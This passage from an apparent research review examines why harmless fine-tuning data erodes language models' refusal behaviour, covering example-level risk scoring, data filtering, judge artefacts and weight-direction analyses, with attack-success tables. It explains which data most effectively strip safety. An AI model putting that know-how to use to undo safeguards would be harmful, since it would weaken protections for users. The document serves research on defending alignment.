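Similarity to harmful examples was not enough by itself either. Without the $g_{\text{safe}}$ term, the highest-ranked Dolly examples produced an attack success rate of only 4.9%, while the lowest-ranked ones produced 47.9%. With the term, the score measures how much an example favors complying over refusing the same request. The score performs better with the term, which suggests that this contrast matters more than general resemblance to harmful text.

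### Lists and the first few words

Many of the selected examples asked for calculations or lists, such as five ways to stay motivated. When He et al. trained on 100 list requests picked at random from Alpaca, the attack success rate was 39.4%. Training on 100 math requests gave a rate of 56.3%.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers rewrote only the answers in 100 random examples, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the clearest evidence that the loss of safety behavior depends on what the model learns from the data, because the requests stayed the same and the answers changed mainly in format. It also shows that a model can lose safety behavior by learning something unrelated to harm.

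Shallow safety alignment, in which refusal depends on the first few words of an answer, could explain this result. Training Llama-2 to begin its answers with "1." makes its usual refusal openings less likely. Once an answer to the forgery question begins with "1.", the most likely continuation is a list of steps. This explanation fits forgetting as well as reversal, since a harmless habit that also depends on the first few words, such as opening every answer with a greeting, should disappear just as easily.

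The gradients support only part of this explanation. The cosine similarity to the harmful examples' gradient was 0.05 for the lists and 0.01 for the GSM8K problems. For random examples it averaged about −0.04, so a first step on them should have made harmful answers slightly less likely, yet training on 100 of them raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%. The initial gradient therefore can't account for all the damage, some of which probably arises in later steps.

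### Scoring single examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to predict the risk of every example in a dataset, not just find the worst ones. They trained one copy of an aligned model on about 3,000 unsafe answers. The resulting change in weights is the "danger direction". They trained another copy with DPO on safety preferences to get a "safety direction".

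To score an example, they calculate the change in weights from one training step on it. For each weight matrix $m$, they scale this change, $\Delta W_m$, to length 1 and compare it with the two directions, also scaled to length 1:

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, so the score is high when the step points toward the danger direction and away from the safety direction. Without the rescaling, short answers tended to get high scores whether or not they were damaging.

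To check the scores, the team divided examples from Alpaca and Dolly into five groups of 1,000 by rank and trained a separate copy of each model on each group, for ten epochs with LoRA. The attack success rates below are for the danger direction built from BeaverTails:

| Model and dataset | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
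| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The rate fell steadily from the highest-risk group to the lowest in 10 of the 12 cases, which include those using a second danger direction built from another dataset. With the gradient method from 2024, it did so in only one of six. On Qwen3 and Dolly, that method's highest-ranked group reached 3.5% while its middle group reached 38.7%, so its success with small sets and Llama-2 did not carry over to these conditions. The new scores, when calculated with Qwen3-8B, also correctly ordered the damage to Qwen3-32B, from 28.9% down to 2.0%.

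Some of the damage may simply come from examples in these supposedly harmless datasets whose content is recognizably less safe than the rest. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues had a separate model rate how safe each example looked. The gap between the groups it ranked riskiest and safest averaged 43.8 percentage points, not far below the 49.9 points for the new scores, though its ranking of the groups in between was much less consistent.

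Fine-tuning on more data of the same kind also did more harm, as fine-tuning on the same amount of riskier data had. As the number of Alpaca examples rose from 3,000 to 50,000, Qwen3's shift along the danger direction grew from about 8 units to 12, and its safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

These measurements don't show fine-tuning reversing the model's safety training. During fine-tuning on harmless data, movement along the danger direction grew steadily, but movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative. A risk score that used only the safety direction was also much weaker than one that used only the danger direction. For Qwen3 on Dolly, the gap between the extreme groups was 20.9 points with the safety score and 64.5 with the danger score.

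This isn't strong evidence against reversal, because the safety direction came from *extra* safety training on a model that was already aligned, and the original alignment update could point in a different direction. The danger direction is also ambiguous, because the team built it through supervised training on requests and answers, the same method they used to fine-tune on Alpaca and Dolly. The danger direction and those fine-tuning updates may therefore share features unrelated to danger. A third direction, built from supervised training on neutral data, would show how much of the movement came from supervised training in general.

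### Filtering a large dataset, and a conflicting result

Other teams have found similar selective effects. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift the model's internal state toward compliance, and likewise compares the 1,000 highest- and lowest-scoring examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made gradient scoring efficient enough to use on the more than 939,000 examples in Tülu 3's supervised training mix. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% compared with the full mix, while the models largely kept their capabilities. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools.

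Guo and colleagues report a contrary result. They fine-tuned aligned models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, on the 100 that conflicted least, and on a random set. All three sets destroyed safety to a similar degree. They conclude that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary to cause this loss, and that gradient conflict is not its main cause.

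The difference could come from the starting models. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat extensively for safety, whereas the main model in Guo and colleagues' analysis was safety-trained on about 10,000 examples. If a model's refusals are fragile enough, almost any data may break them, and every dataset then has much the same effect. A ranking of the data can be tested only when the fine-tuning is mild enough that some groups of data leave the model safe.

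### Similarity between safety data and task data

The studies described so far kept the aligned model fixed and changed the fine-tuning data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the original safety data. They expected safety to be more fragile when this data resembled the later fine-tuning task.

Because developers rarely release their safety data, the team built their own aligned models. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safe answers to harmful prompts, choosing the safe answers from a pool of about 7,800. For each later task, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the same number of least similar examples, and a random set. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal state at the last token of each answer. The two harmless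 tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of dialogue summaries.

The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning, for models with 5,000 safety examples. The last column is the rise in the high-similarity model minus the rise in the low-similarity model.

| Model and task | High similarity | Low similarity | Difference in rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 7.0% → 44.7% | 6.7% → 39.7% | +4.7 |
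| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 7.0% → 39.0% | 6.7% → 35.7% | +3.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 16.7% → 52.8% | 10.3% → 48.7% | −2.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, summaries | 16.7% → 80.3% | 10.3% → 70.0% | +4.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 32.3% → 76.0% | 23.3% → 68.0% | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, summaries | 32.3% → 81.7% | 23.3% → 76.7% | −4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 15.7% → 65.7% | 10.3% → 62.3% | −2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, summaries | 15.7% → 64.7% | 10.3% → 58.3% | +1.0 |
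| Qwen3-0.6B, Alpaca | 11.5% → 72.7% | 12.3% → 70.3% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, summaries | 11.5% → 53.7% | 12.3% → 49.3% | +5.2 |

The high-similarity models ended up less safe in all ten comparisons, and in all eight with 1,000 safety examples. The headline gap is 10.3 points, for Llama-2-13B on dialogue summaries. But several high-similarity models were already less safe before fine-tuning, which accounts for 6.3 of those points.

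Across all 18 comparisons, the high-similarity models' final share of harmful answers averaged 6.3 points higher than the low-similarity models' share, but it had risen by only 2.4 points more. It rose more in 12 of the 18 comparisons. The figures for the rise are approximate because each starting score is an average over models built for four different tasks. Starting scores don't easily explain the result for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples, where the two versions started at 41.7% and 39.7% and ended at 88.3% and 68.3% after training on summaries.

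The evidence therefore suggests that similarity has a small effect on how quickly models lose safety and a larger effect on how safe they were to begin with. The published tables don't include variation between repeated runs, so some of the differences could be noise. For Llama-2-7B with 1,000 safety examples, the random set led to more harm after Alpaca training (56.3%) than the high-similarity set did (48.3%). Selecting the examples closest to one task may also have made the safety data narrower, and narrower data can weaken safety even when it isn't similar to the task.

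### A theory of overlapping data

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyze fine-tuning that mixes safety data with task data. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the training loss is the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on a substitute safety dataset. They prove that the possible decline in safety shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and as the substitute data become more similar to the original.

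Their second theorem limits how much task performance the developer gives up:

$$\text{capability gap} \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers requests $x$ that can occur in both the safety data and the task data, and weights each by its frequency $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ in the safety data. The KL divergence measures how much the safety data's answers, $\hat\mu$, differ from the task's answers, $\mu_f$. If the datasets share no requests, the sum is empty and the gap is zero, so a sufficiently flexible model can fit both datasets.

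School math problems and requests for forged prescriptions have no prompts in common, so according to this theory, a model could learn to solve the math problems without changing how it responds to the requests. The damage seen in practice must come from training on one set of prompts changing the model's responses to others when the data contain no examples of refusals. The theorem doesn't cover this effect.

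The "alignment" data in these experiments was Orca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers from GPT-4, not refusals. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, reduced task performance less than fine-tuning on Alpaca, which overlaps with it considerably. The trade-off therefore also appears when neither dataset has much to do with safety.

### Interference is selective too

Selective damage is strong evidence against random drift, which was already an implausible explanation. A more plausible form of forgetting is interference between tasks. It predicts that fine-tuning data will do more damage when they use the weights that refusal depends on in a conflicting way, which is more likely when the data are similar to the refusal task.

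The same methods also predict effects on skills unrelated to safety. While tuning their method, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity could predict which math questions a model would start answering correctly after training on other math problems. A randomly chosen newly solved question had a higher similarity score than another randomly chosen question 68.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The prediction was only modestly accurate, but it shows that training examples affect some test questions more than others even when refusal is not involved.

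Targeted reversal predicts more specifically that the data that reward compliance do the damage. Some evidence fits this prediction. For example, He and colleagues got better rankings when they contrasted compliance with refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also reports that even ordinary answers can weaken safety when the aligned model would have tended to refuse the instruction. But interference explains this result too, because such instructions activate the refusal mechanism, and fine-tuning then trains the model to respond differently.

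A fair test would have to control the size of the update, which is not the same as the number of examples. Suppose training takes $T$ steps of length $a$, and the average cosine between any two steps is $c$. The total distance moved is then

$$a\sqrt{T + T(T-1)\,c}$$

If the 25 steps are at right angles to each other ($c = 0$), the model moves a distance of $5a$. If their average cosine is 0.5, an invented value, it moves about $18a$. A hundred similar lists could therefore move a model several times as far as a hundred varied examples.

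Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group of lists. The resulting model gave harmful answers 56.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. They attribute the difference to the group's uniformity, but the list format could also have contributed. A better comparison would stop each run once the model's predictions on neutral prompts had changed by the same amount.

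The runs should also make equal progress on the new task. The GSM8K experiment by He and colleagues nearly meets this condition. The model solved 18.4% of the math problems before training and 21.0% after training on either the highest-ranked or the random examples. Attack success rates were 53.4% and 41.0% respectively, but the random runs varied so much that this difference may not be real. Training on the lowest-ranked examples led to a much lower attack success rate, 19.4%, but the model then solved only 19.2% of the problems. These gains are too small to show whether the model could have learned the task properly without losing safety.

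Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety comparisons should start from a measurable goal on the new task, and their results support this. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions with written reasoning, it gained 54 points on the task and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.8% to 5.7%. When it was fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, it gained less than 5 points and its rate of harmful answers appeared to rise to 35.8%. The multiple-choice data had taught the Qwen models to answer even harmful requests with single letters, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Comparing datasets with different answer formats can therefore create a false difference in safety.

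Even with both of those controls, selective damage to refusal would not show whether the cause was forgetting or reversal. Telling them apart requires a comparison with a harmless skill that has its own conflicting data. One option is a habit of ending every recipe with a joke, provided it matched refusal in timing, amount of training and sensitivity. Researchers could score neutral examples twice, first by how strongly their gradients push the model toward complying rather than refusing, and then by how strongly they push it toward leaving out the joke. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on the examples that conflict most with refusal and another on examples that conflict equally strongly with the joke habit, matching the size of the update and the gain on the new task.

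| | Data that conflict with refusal | Data that conflict with the jokes |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic forgetting** | Refusal weakens and the jokes mostly survive | The jokes weaken by about as much and refusal mostly survives |
| **Targeted reversal** | Refusal weakens sharply and the jokes survive | The jokes weaken less than refusal did, and refusal may weaken too |
| **General reversion** | Both weaken | Both weaken |

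## Experiments that compare safety with other skills

The three accounts differ most clearly on what else a model loses along with refusal. It is hard to find a skill similar enough to refusal for a meaningful comparison.

### Pretrained knowledge and later skills

Experiments often compare safety with performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that mostly tests knowledge from pretraining. Following instructions, keeping to a format and holding a conversation are fairer comparisons because, like refusal, they come mostly from post-training. The choice of comparison can determine whether the loss appears specific to safety. In the bar-exam experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the smaller model's MMLU score barely changed, while instruction following, mathematics and refusal all fell.

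In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) divide a model's abilities into what it can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. Refusal is a default behavior, like the usual length of an answer. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on legal or medical data and compared each with its starting version. The losses went well beyond factual knowledge and were most noticeable in robustness, default behaviors and consistency over several turns of conversation. Supervised fine-tuning caused greater losses than DPO.

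A model that scores well on one post-training skill after fine-tuning may have become worse at others. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

Averages can also hide whether safety falls more than other skills. The main comparison by Thede and colleagues combines refusal with other default behaviors, such as answer length and hedging. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it measured forgetting by averaging two safety tests with tests of mathematics and other skills. If that average falls by ten points, refusal may have fallen by much more or not at all.

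### Safety first or safety last

In an early experiment on the order of training, Ung and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then a general task, and also in the opposite order. The safety tasks were judging whether statements were toxic (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on social stereotypes (BBQ), and replying gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The general tasks were answering school science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0).

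The design held constant several things that usually differ. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, every stage had 100 training steps, and the main runs used the same learning rate and batch size for both stages. The table shows how much the model's accuracy on the first task fell during training on the second, averaged over three runs. A negative number means accuracy improved.

| General task | Safety task | Points lost on the general task when it came first | Points lost on the safety task when it came first |
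|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, with an average drop of 17.9 points compared with 3.8 for the general task. But the model had learned some of the general tasks so poorly that its scores had little room to fall. CommonsenseQA 2.0 has yes-or-no questions, and the model got only 61.1% of them right immediately after training, about 11 points better than guessing. Training on ToxiGen then removed 84% of that advantage. When the model learned ToxiGen first and CommonsenseQA 2.0 second, it lost 92% of its advantage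 over guessing on ToxiGen, so the two tasks were about equally fragile.

The same adjustment reverses the result for CommonsenseQA 2.0 and BBQ. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 33% right. BBQ lost 21% of its advantage over guessing, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 lost 67%. The gap between ARC and BBQ is too large for the adjustment to explain, since BBQ lost about two-thirds of its advantage and ARC lost almost nothing.

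The model may have kept its performance on ARC because it already knew most of the science from pretraining and only had to learn the answer format. Most of the safety tasks also used a question-and-answer format, and Ung and colleagues suggest this helped the model keep its earlier style of response. The skills needed for BBQ probably depended more on the recent training. If so, the experiment partly repeats the comparison between new skills and pretrained knowledge.

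None of the tasks tested refusal. The researchers started from the pretrained model because a chat model's refusals could have interfered with their measurements. Of the three safety tasks, performance fell least on SaFeRDialogues, the only task with open-ended answers. An automatic classifier scored those answers for toxicity, so a reply could pass without being especially graceful. Later research on task order is mostly about how to protect safety, not why models lose it.

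Ung and colleagues also found that the loss was uneven across the groups of people that the safety questions concerned. They defined "biased forgetting" for a group $g$ as

$$\text{biased forgetting}_g = \text{forgetting}_g - \text{forgetting}_{\text{all}}$$

The largest loss was 10.1 points, for statements about Muslims when CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed ToxiGen. Statements about Muslims had the largest loss after each of the three general tasks, and losses for statements about Jewish and Native American people were often among the largest. On BBQ, the largest loss was 4.5 points, for questions about age.

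The 13 groups in ToxiGen ranked fairly similarly after ARC and after CommonsenseQA, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. This is some evidence against chance, since one group would always look worst even if the differences were random. The similarity could come from the trained model that each second stage started from, which may have learned to judge statements about some groups less securely than others. The result suggests that safety training produces many separate pieces of learning that can weaken at different rates, so a single safety score may hide a large loss in a particular area.

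### Refusal after training on code

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, report a case in which other skills collapsed and refusal didn't. They used LoRA to fine-tune two assistants on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with 374 training examples:

| Test | Gemma 2 2B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
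| Python problems (the new task) | 51.1 → 40.0 | 59.3 → 57.9 |
| School mathematics | 58.5 → 19.3 | 72.6 → 18.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 28.1 → 22.9 | 31.4 → 23.3 |
| Science questions | 74.7 → 71.6 | 78.2 → 59.1 |
| Database queries | 13.9 → 5.1 | 20.5 → 17.6 |
| Instruction following | 57.6 → 60.2 | 73.7 → 68.8 |

On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, Gemma refused 98.5% before training and 98.8% afterward. Llama started at 97.7%, and Wu and colleagues report that its safety hardly changed either. Refusal held up while mathematical skill did not, which at face value is the opposite of what targeted reversal predicts. Interference between tasks could explain this if writing code relies more on the weights that matter for mathematics than on those that matter for refusal.

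However, the refusal rates may not come from the models with severe forgetting. The models in the table above lost an average of 38.2% (Gemma) and 34.7% (Llama) of their original scores on the mathematics, science and database tests, but Wu and colleagues list average losses of only 1.7% and 1.6% next to the refusal rates. The figure for Llama matches a separate run with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, which is 200 times lower than the one that caused the large losses. Wu and colleagues write that refusal survived severe forgetting of other skills, but their results don't show this if they measured refusal in the models with small losses.

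Even if the refusal rates do come from the damaged models, AdvBench is too easy to reveal a moderate loss of safety. Its requests are blunt, and both models refused nearly all of them. The training also made both models worse at the Python problems it was meant to teach, so they did not lose old skills while gaining a new one. Not every model was damaged. After the same training, Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics rose from 31.7% to 36.9%.

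Harmful fine-tuning tends to produce the opposite pattern, removing refusal while preserving other skills. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried up to 40 settings for each attack on each of 21 models. They reported the most harmful result among those where the score on a harder version of MMLU fell by no more than 10%. Mistral-7B-Instruct's harmfulness rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they selected results in which knowledge survived, its survival isn't evidence of a selective loss.

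Hossain and colleagues also measured instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding. When the knowledge score fell by at least 10%, each of the other scores did too in 79% to 89% of cases. When the search for the most harmful settings ran without the limit, Qwen3-8B's knowledge score dropped from 59% to 18%. A model can therefore get a high harmfulness score after losing most of its other abilities.

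### How general damage can look like lost safety

Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied this problem by fine-tuning four models on five harmless datasets. The datasets contained everyday instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8K), science problems with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). They used LoRA at rank 16 or 64, applied either to all the main layers or to only two parts of the attention mechanism, for a total of 80 training runs. They tested each run after each of its five epochs.

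The safety test combined 1,840 prompts from four sources: 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, another 500 BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful, 440 from SORRY-Bench, and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not, and the judge model released with SORRY-Bench classified whether the tested model had complied with the request. The team also used GPT-2 to measure the answers' perplexity, which is higher when GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability, as a rough check for incoherence.

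Harmfulness usually peaked within the first two epochs, while accuracy on the new task usually peaked at the end of training. Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama ended less safe on average. A study that stopped after one epoch would therefore tend to report a loss of safety that further training might have reduced. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovered.

For each of the four tasks with checkable answers, the table gives the harmfulness rate of the version that performed best on the new task:

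| Fine-tuning data | Form of the answers | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | Worked solution | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | Written explanation | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | One letter | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Questions about a passage | True or false | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

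The two large increases occurred because the Qwen models tended to answer safety prompts with single letters, which Llama Guard often marked as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar problem after training on true-or-false questions. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, it answered "FALSE", which neither gave help nor refused the request, and the judge marked the answer as unsafe.

This kind of error can look convincingly like targeted reversal. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, it answers everything with a letter, and the judge marks 400 of those letters as harmful. The measured attack success rate rises from 5% to 40%, while the model's MMLU score hardly changes because MMLU only requires a letter. The model appears to have kept its knowledge and lost its safety, but it has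 actually lost the ability to write a sentence. A test of conversation or instruction following would have revealed the problem.

Damage to a model's other skills can also make it look safer than it is. Hossain and colleagues scored answers on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing the answers were. After tampering, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models refused about as often as the pretrained versions but tended to score as more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers. By the same logic, a fine-tuned model that has stopped refusing but can no longer explain things clearly will get a low harmfulness score.

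Knowledge scores can mislead in a similar way. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist tampering. It scored about 18% on knowledge, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, but eight points of that 27-point gap arose because the model didn't give its answers in the requested format.

Different judges and prompts can give conflicting safety results even when the model's answers are coherent. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose overall. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on the 500 clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts.

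Chance variation between fine-tuning runs adds to the uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores varied among five models fine-tuned on Alpaca in the same way. It also gives examples of abusive answers from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that still refused many requests. A refusal rate alone would not measure a change in the answers the model does give.

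### What a fair comparison skill would need

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) offers a possible starting point for a fair comparison. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often the model refused 100 harmful prompts and the length of its answers to 300 prompts that invite a long explanation but ask for a very brief one. Measuring both behaviors in the same model at the same time avoids many of the problems above. But brevity is a poor match for refusal in one respect, because fine-tuning on short answers directly trains brevity.

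Timing and amount of training matter too. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), models that had learned about safety during pretraining stayed almost as safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Models that had received safety training only during instruction tuning were less robust, though all the models had resisted attacks well at first. Refusal can therefore last when a model learns it early, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning early from that of learning from more data. Experiments that compare refusal with another skill should therefore teach both at the same stage and with the same amount of data, most simply by mixing in equal numbers of examples of each.

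The answers should also be about the same length, because a longer answer has more tokens that could be wrong. If each of $n$ tokens has to be right and each is independently right with probability $p$, the whole answer succeeds with probability $p^n$. Suppose fine-tuning lowers $p$ from 0.999 to 0.995. The success rate then falls from 98% to 90% for a 20-token answer, and from 74% to 22% for a 300-token answer. This exaggerates the effect, since a real answer can contain small errors and still succeed. Even so, the success rate could easily fall less for short refusals than for long mathematical solutions, even if fine-tuning reduced per-token accuracy equally for both.

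Differences in how close behaviors start to 100% can distort the comparison just as badly. Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever an internal score is above zero, and the scores are normally distributed with a mean $m$ standard deviations above zero. The model then refuses a share $\Phi(m)$ of the prompts, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1.5 standard deviations, a behavior that starts at $m = 3$ falls from 99.9% to 93.3%, while one that starts at $m = 1$ falls from 84.1% to 30.9%.

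This could explain why models seem to refuse reliably on AdvBench but not on prompts designed to get around refusal. Matching the starting scores of two behaviors doesn't ensure a fair comparison if both are near 100%, because one may be able to weaken much more than the other before its score changes. Researchers could instead compare how much more probable the trained response is than its alternative, such as "I can't help with that" against "Sure, here is how". They could also use test prompts that range from easy to difficult.

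Refusal also differs from most harmless skills in that it withholds help. Researchers could control for this by training a model to decline requests about crimes, decline requests about chess, and begin every answer about gardening with a fixed sentence. Each behavior would have the same number of examples, openings of similar length, and near misses that require an ordinary answer, such as a question about checkers. The researchers would check that the three behaviors were equally secure, then fine-tune the model on mathematics problems that mention none of these subjects.

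If fine-tuning weakened all three behaviors equally, forgetting or general reversion would be enough to explain the loss of refusal. If the model started answering questions about both crimes and chess but kept its gardening sentence, training on helpful answers had probably weakened its tendency to decline questions in general. If only the refusals about crimes disappeared, the explanation would have to involve something particular to harmful requests, such as what the model had learned about them in pretraining.

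## Measurements inside fine-tuned models

Two models can refuse equally often for different internal reasons, so several teams have compared models' weights and activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning reverses the change that post-training made, the model should move back toward its state before post-training more than chance would predict, and blocking that movement should protect refusal. If refusal fades because learning a new task interferes with it, that task should rely on the same parts of the network as refusal.

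### A direction back toward earlier training

The most direct evidence of backward movement comes from *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, which describes a "reversion direction" in a model's activations. This direction points from the aligned model back toward a "witness", which stands in for patterns of behavior that formed during the dominant early phase of training and can't be observed directly. The direction therefore comes from the model's training history, not from comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

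Let $h_{\text{aligned}}$ and $h_{\text{early}}$ be the activations of an aligned model and of a stand-in for its past, and let $h_t$ be the activations after $t$ steps of fine-tuning. A test for backward movement then has the general form

$$\cos_t = \frac{(h_t - h_{\text{aligned}})\cdot(h_{\text{early}} - h_{\text{aligned}})}{\lVert h_t - h_{\text{aligned}}\rVert\;\lVert h_{\text{early}} - h_{\text{aligned}}\rVert}$$

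A cosine of 1 means that the model has moved straight back along the direction, and 0 means that it has moved at right angles to it. In the paper's main experiments, the cosine was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 at both step 20 and step 100. The squared cosine is the share of the movement, measured by squared length, that lies along the direction, and it rose from 18% to 42%. Cosines near zero would have counted against the hypothesis.

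The researchers then blocked movement along this direction during fine-tuning. At step 100 the cosine was −0.21, meaning the model had moved slightly away from its earlier state. Its harmfulness was 8.5%, compared with 19.0% without the block, and it learned the new task almost as well. This suggests that the backward movement contributed to the damage and was not just a side effect of fine-tuning.

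However, blocking any large part of a model's movement might protect its safety somewhat. Removing a component with a cosine of 0.65 shortens the movement by about a quarter. If damage grew with the square of the distance, regardless of direction, this shortening alone would reduce the damage by 42%, compared with the observed 55% drop in harmfulness. The result is therefore convincing only to the extent that blocking an equally large part of the movement in another direction protects safety less.

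Almost any systematic movement would pass the paper's comparison with chance. The comparison used random directions spread evenly over the whole activation space, and all 24 measurements, taken at various steps of several runs, exceeded the 99th percentile. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, typical of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that percentile is a cosine of only about 0.04.

Changes in activations tend to be concentrated in far fewer dimensions. In four fine-tuned models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that a small fraction of the directions it tracked accounted for most of the shift. If changes were spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the 99th percentile of cosines expected by chance would be about 0.50. Over 10 dimensions, it would be about 0.69, which is higher than the cosine of 0.65. A stricter test would use directions that training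 produces, such as the direction toward a sister model tuned for another purpose. If fine-tuning moved the model just as strongly toward its sister, the match with its own earlier version would mean little.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents only refusal. If the stand-in resembles a pretrained model, the direction includes everything that post-training changed. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning causes general reversion, but as the two-parameter example showed, a high cosine could also result from a loss of refusal alone.

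The blocking experiment could distinguish general reversion from targeted reversal if it also measured other skills. The block should protect instruction following along with refusal if the reversion is general, but mainly refusal if the reversal is targeted. Good performance on the new task doesn't distinguish the two.

Fine-tuning can restore a model's earlier behavior without restoring its earlier weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* removed refusal from five models by editing their weights. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then restored 69% of the lost refusal on average while undoing less than 1% of the edit.

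### The search for a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for the safety change in the weights of five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version, then broke this alignment update into separate directions, ranked by how much of the change each one carried. The top $k$ directions span a subspace, which is like a flat sheet in a higher-dimensional space.

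Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and calculated how much of each fine-tuning update $\Delta$ fell inside the subspace:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

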